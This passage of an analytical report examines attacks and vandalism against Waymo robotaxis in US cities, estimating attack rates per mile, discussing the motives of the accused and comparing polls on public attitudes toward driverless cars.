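Chandler police went to at least 20 incidents involving Waymo vans in the 18 months to mid-2021, according to Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler*. That total includes fender benders and crashes in which the other driver fled, so comparing it with the earlier Chandler figure of 21 doesn't show whether attacks had become more or less common. The harassment was mostly mild. Someone threw an ice cream cone, two motorcyclists blocked a van in a parking lot, and a pedestrian punched a van and knocked its mirror out of place. A man also threw eggs at several vans, but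 their backup drivers didn't want the police to contact them, Gizmodo Australia reported.

### The counts since 2023

Later figures come from activists, prosecutors and Waymo as well as the police.

| Place and period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chandler, 2017–2018 | At least 21 | Attacks, mostly from police reports |
| Chandler, 18 months to mid-2021 | At least 20 | Police call-outs, including ordinary crashes |
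| San Francisco, 2023 | "Dozens" | Conings over a few months, from a press report |
| San Francisco, June 24–26, 2024 | 20 | Cars with slashed tires |
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | At least 6 | Cars damaged during protests |
| San Francisco, July–August 2025 | 4 | Incidents in the charges against one man |
| Denver, autumn 2026 | About 30 | Incidents that Waymo linked to one man |

Figures can differ even for one night of violence. Waymo said at least six cars were damaged in the Los Angeles protests, while NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* reported that people set fire to five on the Sunday. Both figures can be right, since a car with a broken windshield is damaged but not burned.

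The table doesn't show a trend, because few of its rows measure the same thing in the same way. All the rows are from the United States, so they don't show how often people attack robotaxis in Wuhan or elsewhere in China.

### A rate for Denver

The Denver case is the best for estimating a rate, because the count comes from Waymo's own records and the approximate size of the local fleet is known. The period is less certain, because neither Jalopnik, which quotes the police report, nor Stumpf gives the dates of the first and last incidents. They spanned two months at most, since Waymo started its Denver service in September 2026 and the police report dates from October.

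Suppose they took six weeks and Waymo had 100 cars in the city. That makes 600 vehicle-weeks, and

600 / 30 = 20,

or one incident for every 20 weeks that a car spent in service. Over four weeks the figure would be about 13, and over eight weeks about 27. Waymo had reached 100 cars by late November and may have had fewer when the eggings began, in which case each car met the man more often than this.

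A rate per mile makes it possible to compare Denver with the rest of the country. Stumpf reports that Waymo's fleet adds about 4 million miles a week. With roughly 4,000 cars, each one drives about 1,000 miles a week. If the Denver cars drove as much as the others, they covered 600,000 miles in six weeks, and the rate was

30 / 0.6 = 50 incidents per million miles.

In the same six weeks, the whole fleet drove about 24 million miles. Thirty attacks over that distance is a national rate of 1.25 per million miles. If the assumptions about the period are right, the real rate was at least that high, and it was probably higher because other attacks surely went uncounted. Denver's rate was 40 times this minimum.

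### Why a few people distort the average

Denver's attack rate was due to one man, so it is weak evidence of how people there treat robotaxis. A city of the same size with as many robotaxis might have had almost no attacks without someone like him.

San Francisco's tire slashings had a similar effect on the figures for 2024. Teoh and colleagues cite 13.5 million miles driven there by Waymo's cars without a driver that year, so 20 slashed cars come to about 1.5 per million miles. That average doesn't reflect the risk on any particular day, because all 20 attacks happened within three days, when the fleet probably drove about 110,000 miles. The slashing rate was about 180 per million miles over those days and zero for the rest of the year.

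The same thing happens when someone averages across cities. Imagine ten cities that each have five isolated attacks a year, and suppose two of them also have a repeat offender who commits 25 more. The average is

(10 × 5 + 2 × 25) / 10 = 10 attacks per city.

Eight cities had five attacks each and two had 30 each. If the police caught the repeat offender in each of those two cities, the average across all ten would fall by half, even though the cars and other residents' feelings about them had not changed.

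This is close to the known cases. If the accusations are right, four people account for about 57 incidents: the alleged Jeep driver in Chandler, the person charged with 17 tire slashings, the man charged over four incidents in 2025, and the man in Denver. For estimating a rate, those incidents are closer to four observations than to 57. A count of 30 is therefore a weaker sample than it looks, because the next city's count will depend mainly on whether it has someone like the man in Denver.

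### Whether attacks are rare

Waymo described the Chandler attacks as a small fraction of its operations, and in 2026 its spokesperson called the six-minute attack on Doug Fulop's car a "rare occurrence". The company doesn't seem to have given a count to support either claim.

For a passenger, the claim is probably true. Suppose the national rate is ten times the minimum from Denver, or 12.5 attacks per million miles. On a ride of 5 miles, the chance of an attack would be

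5 × 12.5 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 16,000.

Someone who took two such rides a week could expect an attack about once in 150 years. Most attacks would be much milder than the one Fulop experienced, since an egg thrown at a window and a man trying to break the window each count as one incident in this rate. Even in Denver, at 50 incidents per million miles, the chance of an attack on a 5-mile ride would have been about 1 in 4,000.

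Attacks can be very unlikely on any given ride and still be frequent for the company and the police. At 4 million miles a week, the minimum rate means five attacks a week, and ten times that rate means 50, or about seven a day. Waymo would then need people to clean and repair cars, collect video and talk to investigators as a regular part of its business.

Waymo is in the best position to replace these guesses with a number. It already publishes four data files covering its mileage, individual crashes and comparisons with human drivers, but none of them is a count of attacks.

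### Whether attacks are rising

Lega Nerd's *I robotaxi di Google hanno un problema di vandalismo* (2025) is typical of articles that describe a growing problem without figures. It reported that vandals had damaged numerous Waymos in recent months and quoted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who called the attacks a crime. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) predicted that such incidents would multiply as Waymos became more common. That is reasonable, but with enough new cars, the number of attacks could rise even if people attacked each car less often.

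Waymo's mileage has grown so much that the number of attacks could rise even as the rate per mile falls. Its cars drove about 39 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. Waymo put the fleet's running total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 and 271.3 million at the end of June 2026. That is about 100 million miles in six months, or five times the pace of 2024. At that pace, there would have to be five times as many attacks as in 2024 to keep the rate per mile the same.

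Raw crash counts can be misleading. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). These figures include crashes of every kind, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026.

In 2024 the cars drove 5.03 million miles in Los Angeles and had 13.7 crashes per million miles. From January 2025 to June 2026 they drove about 62 million miles. Even if all 405 crashes up to October 2026 had happened within that distance, the rate would have been 6.5 per million miles. So the yearly count tripled, but the rate fell by more than half. Part of the fall comes from the June 2025 rule change, which removed some minor crashes from the data. Waymo crashes across California also rose, from 304 in 2024 to more than 590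 in 2025, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

A count can also grow faster than the fleet for reasons that have little to do with how often the counted events happen. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that Waymo got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, then 8,309 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, or about nine times as many per year. Waymo's mileage in the Bay Area grew to at most three and a half times the 2024 level over roughly the same period. The cars may have parked illegally more often, but parking officers may also have become quicker to ticket them.

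Counts of attacks have a similar problem, because Waymo has changed how it responds to attacks. In Chandler it sometimes withheld video from the police, but by 2024 it was suing people in San Francisco, and in Denver it asked for criminal charges. Suppose people attack Waymos 40 times every year, and the share the company reports to the police rises from a quarter to three-quarters. Police records would show an increase from 10 attacks to 30, even though the actual number hadn't changed.

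The number of attacks has probably risen since 2024, if only because Waymo now operates in more cities and drives many more miles. There is no good evidence that the rate per mile has risen. The largest known series of attacks have stayed about the same size, with 20 slashed cars in 2024 and about 30 incidents in Denver in 2026, while mileage grew fivefold. This is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen, because each series depends heavily on one person and smaller attacks may never become public.

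Monthly counts for each city, published with the mileage, would settle the question. Waymo evidently has the records to produce them, since its investigator gave a Denver detective a total for one man.

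## Who does it and why

Nobody has publicly established why a man in Denver trapped and egged Waymos about 30 times. Jalopnik treated his car's link to Lyft drivers as the explanation, but even if he drives for Lyft, he could dislike Waymo for another reason.

In many attacks, witnesses and prosecutors describe what someone did, and other people then suggest a motive. The accused have little in common. In the San Francisco and Los Angeles cases, they are a 14-year-old boy, a 36-year-old woman and two men aged 39 and 45, and these are only the people the police found.

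### Motives that people have stated

The best evidence of motive comes from Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the 2023 conings, because its members explained why they did it. KQED reported that they were protesting against the use of San Francisco as a testing ground. Manissa Maharawal, a researcher who has studied the city's technology protests, said companies try things out there with "very little input from anyone who lives here". Earlier protesters had blocked Google's commuter buses and thrown rental scooters into the bay.

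The group also had other motives. It kept a catalog of hundreds of near misses and blunders, including blocked crosswalks and bike paths, and had long campaigned against cars of every kind. One organizer said the members had also thought a cone on such an expensive machine would be "a funny image".

The Santa Monica residents who obstructed Waymos near a charging site complained that the cars beeped and hummed around the clock. The city demanded that the charging sites shut for part of each day, Waymo sued, and the city countersued, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026).

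Among violent attackers, the man who attacked Doug Fulop's Waymo in January 2026 stated his motive most clearly when he raged at the riders for giving money to a robot. Fulop said the man seemed extremely angry at the car but not drugged or otherwise impaired, according to Griffith in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*. But his anger at a "robot" could have been about lost jobs, technology companies or machines in general.

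Commentators have offered broader explanations of why a robotaxi might be a tempting target, but none is based on an attacker's own account. In Marketplace's *When driverless cars are attacked, who’s the target?* (2024), Douglas Rushkoff of Queens College called the cars "the vulnerable extension of the tech bro billionaires". Koopman pointed instead to blocked emergency crews, clogged traffic and well-known crashes, though he saw no excuse for vandalism. Both spoke just after the Chinatown arson, when little was known about what had provoked it. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* proposes that people who are angry about AI harass Waymos because they can't vandalize a chatbot.

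### Distress, drink and fun

SFist wrote that San Franciscans have all seen or heard of a drunk or angry person lashing out at a Waymo, but gave no figures. The criminal cases contain only hints about motive. Prosecutors said the man charged over four incidents in 2025 "yelled incoherently" before he stomped on an occupied car's windshield, according to KTVU's *Man charged for vandalism of Waymo cars in San Francisco*. La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles* (2026) reported that the man on the roof in East Hollywood in July 2026 shouted at the car's sensors and at other drivers. He may have objected to the cameras or been shouting at everything around him.

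The 2024 tire slashings are harder to interpret. The public defender described the accused woman as needing help. But the police list in The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024) gives 17 separate times over almost 31 hours, at places from the waterfront to the edge of Golden Gate Park. If the accusation is right, she repeatedly picked out Waymos, which doesn't look like a single burst of anger. But she also allegedly slashed the tires of a rental car and a tow truck. Distress and a dislike of Waymo could both have played a part.

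### Were the Los Angeles cars singled out?

People disagree about why protesters burned Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) reported that it wasn't clear whether anyone had chosen the cars deliberately. They may simply have been nearby, and vandals also damaged Lime rental scooters.

de Guzman and Sutherland collected two other explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported that people vandalized the cars partly to obstruct traffic, a traditional protest tactic. Some social media users said protesters saw the cars as "part of the police surveillance state". That fear has some basis, since police have begun to look to Waymo's cameras for footage, according to 404 Media. But the slogans that it saw on several cars attacked ICE, the federal immigration agency, and not Waymo.

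Wccftech's *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars* at first said that protesters had summoned the cars, but later withdrew the claim as an error.

It would help to know how many ordinary cars were parked on the same streets, and how many of them protesters damaged, to judge whether they singled out Waymos. If only the five Waymos among 100 parked cars burned, chance would be a poor explanation, but the same result would be unsurprising if there were only six cars. Even a clear preference for Waymos wouldn't show why people chose them. Someone who wants to block a road might choose a Waymo because of its cameras, or because it has no driver to object and no owner living nearby.

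### What residents told the regulator

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, examined objections among a wider group. The study analyzed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) that San Franciscans sent to California's Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023 about paid driverless rides.

Nordhoff read the comments and sorted the objections into themes, then chose keywords for each theme. A computer program counted a sentence under a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords. For example, a sentence with both "oppose" and "cameras" would count as a privacy objection.

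| Objection | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Near misses, collisions and other conflicts | 76 |
| No driver to make eye contact with | 76 |
| Blocked roads and congestion | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Cameras and privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| No say in the decision to deploy the cars | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Lost driving jobs | 19 |
| Harm to transit, walking and cycling | 17 |
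| Nobody to hold liable | 16 |

The list of objections is more reliable than the counts. The program found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes five comments that accuse the cars of breaking traffic rules. It found one sentence about safety benefits, although the paper quotes eight comments from people who supported the cars. Together, the themes cover at most 422 sentences, or 18 percent of the total. Job losses may rank low because people described them in words that weren't on the program's list.

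The comments don't represent the city's views either, because people with strong views are more likely to write to a regulator than people who hardly notice the cars. Writers could also read earlier comments, which may have influenced their own. Few said they had ridden in a robotaxi, and Nordhoff had no information about their age or income. The comments also don't show what motivates attackers, since the writers chose to object through an official process.

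### What the surveys show

Polls of San Francisco voters give a more favorable picture. In *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), GrowSF reports that 67 percent of 802 voters polled in July 2025 supported allowing "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads and provide passenger service", while 29 percent were opposed. In September 2023, 44 percent were in favor and 51 percent against. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favors the cars, but the question's wording seems neutral.

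A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which the trade magazine Mass Transit republished, found less enthusiasm. In that poll, 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent viewed them negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. The two polls may still be consistent. Support would again be 67 percent if about 25 of those 39 points came from people who would still allow the cars.

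San Francisco has roughly half a million registered voters, so 18 percent is about 90,000 people, far more than the number known to have attacked a robotaxi. Women and people over 65 were less favorable toward robotaxis in the Chronicle's poll, but most of the accused are men and none is near 65. A shift in public opinion may therefore not change the number of attacks much.

National surveys mostly measure people's willingness to ride in a driverless car. They include Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), Batur and Pendyala's university survey in *America meets the self-driving car*, and a 2025 survey by the motorists' association AAA that InsideEVs reported. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey about legality.

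| Survey | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort with riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Comfort with riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| AAA, 2025 | 888 people | Trust in self-driving cars | 13% trust them, 61% are afraid |
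| Kothari, January 2026 | More than 3,000 US consumers | Whether robotaxis should be legal | 52% yes in Waymo's service areas, 34% elsewhere |

People who attack robotaxis are outside the car, so survey questions about riding in one are of little use for understanding them. Batur and Pendyala also asked about walking or cycling near a self-driving car, and only 22 percent of respondents felt comfortable doing so. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, reported in *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that 81 percent of people in its poll were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars.

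No pollster seems to have asked whether people approve of vandalizing robotaxis. The closest question was about a wave of attacks on Tesla cars and dealerships, which were linked to Elon Musk's role in politics. RMG Research asked, "are the attacks on Tesla and Tesla vehicles justified?" and 19 percent said yes, 70 percent said no and 11 percent weren't sure, according to The Daily Signal. The question began by calling such attacks difficult to see, which may have discouraged people from saying yes. Most of the anger was at Musk, so the result can't be applied to Waymo.

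### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72 percent of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders. Pew counted only people who were extremely or very comfortable, and 40 percent of riders and 5 percent of non-riders met that standard.

In a Cox Automotive survey, 83 percent of robotaxi riders said their view had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is some evidence that a ride changes people's minds. But about one in five people in that survey said they had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 5 percent in Pew's and 7 percent in Batur and Pendyala's, so its sample or its question must have been quite different.

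People who already like robotaxis are also more likely to book a ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7 percent of adults had ridden in one and 72 percent of those riders were comfortable with them, so comfortable riders make up about 5 percent of all adults. Since 25 percent of all adults are comfortable, four-fifths of comfortable people have never ridden. Every comfortable rider could have come from this larger group of people who were comfortable before riding, so the gap between riders and non-riders could exist even if no ride had changed anybody's mind. A fair test would give free rides to people chosen at random and survey everyone before and after.

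The difference between places has a similar weakness, because Waymo chose its cities and their residents may have liked new technology before the cars came. Familiarity also doesn't always help a company. In a poll by the advocacy group SAVE-US, 36 percent of people in Austin considered self-driving vehicles safe, more than in Dallas or Houston. But Austin also had the largest share, 73 percent, who said Tesla should not operate its robotaxis (FOX 7 Austin's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*).

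### Safety, access and consent

The companies' best argument is that their cars prevent injuries. Until recently, this argument relied heavily on Waymo's own comparisons. Axios (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found in July 2026 that Waymo's robotaxis were in fewer crashes than human drivers. Someone who burns a Waymo to make the streets safer is therefore probably destroying a car that is safer than one driven by a person.

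Waymo also says that it makes transportation more accessible. A blind person can travel alone in a robotaxi, and there is no driver to refuse a guide dog. Some people who wrote to the commission disagreed. One older resident couldn't use a robotaxi without help getting in and buckling the seat belt, and a blind worker feared that a car would hit him or his dog at a crossing.

Critics have a strong point about consent, because state agencies decided where the cars could run and residents never voted on it. The commission approved the expansion in August 2023, and a month later 51 percent of San Francisco voters opposed the cars. A referendum on allowing them might well have failed then, but it would probably have passed by July 2025.

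Majority support doesn't fully answer the objection of the resident who told the commission about being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing". People on the street share the risk but not the companies' profits. But nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk from new teenage drivers either, and pedestrians may be safer around a Waymo. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI, and riders were as likely to want this as anyone else.

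### Unions and local politics

About 85 percent of 4,631 Americans expected driverless cars to cost jobs, according to an analysis of Pew data reported in KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026), although the answers may be several years old. People with more education and income were more willing to ride in driverless cars but also more likely to expect them to harm jobs.

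Drivers' unions have turned this fear into organized opposition. The Chronicle reported that unions representing ride-hailing drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter rules. In July 2026, La Opinión reported that unionized drivers were promoting a California bill against autonomous vehicles. Labor activists and ride-hailing drivers also used San Francisco's hearing on the December 2025 power cut to air their complaints, according to Futurism. There is no public evidence that any union has organized or encouraged attacks.

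Opponents have also tried to give local governments more control over robotaxis. After a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known San Francisco shop cat, in October 2025, a county supervisor held a rally and proposed a non-binding resolution in favor of letting counties regulate the cars. The resolution failed. In the Chronicle's poll, 30 percent of progressives opposed the cars, compared with 10 percent of moderates. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, said progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens jobs.

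### Whether failures lead to attacks

The known cases are weak evidence that people attack robotaxis more often after a well-publicized failure, though the idea seems plausible. The man who attacked Fulop's car did so within six weeks of the power cut, but he shouted about money and robots. The Chinatown arson came four months after the Cruise crash, which is a long delay if anger over the crash prompted it.

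To test whether attacks increase after robotaxi failures, a researcher would need the date and place of every attack, preferably from company records, because reporters may look harder for attacks after a failure. The researcher should also list the failures before looking at the attacks. Otherwise it would be easy to find an embarrassing incident shortly before almost any attack.

Small numbers are another problem. Suppose a city normally has two attacks a week, and four occur in the week after a failure. Random variation alone would produce four or more in about 14 percent of weeks. If the weeks after five separate failures brought 20 attacks in total instead of the usual 10, chance would be a much less likely explanation, because it would produce a total that high only about 0.3 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, so a series by one person should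 count as one attack.

Comparing San Francisco with other cities would also help. If attacks per mile rose there after the power cut but stayed level in Phoenix and Los Angeles, the failure would be a more likely cause than the season or national news about AI. Even then, anger might not be the reason, because hundreds of cars stopped in the street also give people more chances to attack one. The researcher would have to separate attacks during the failure from those in the following weeks.
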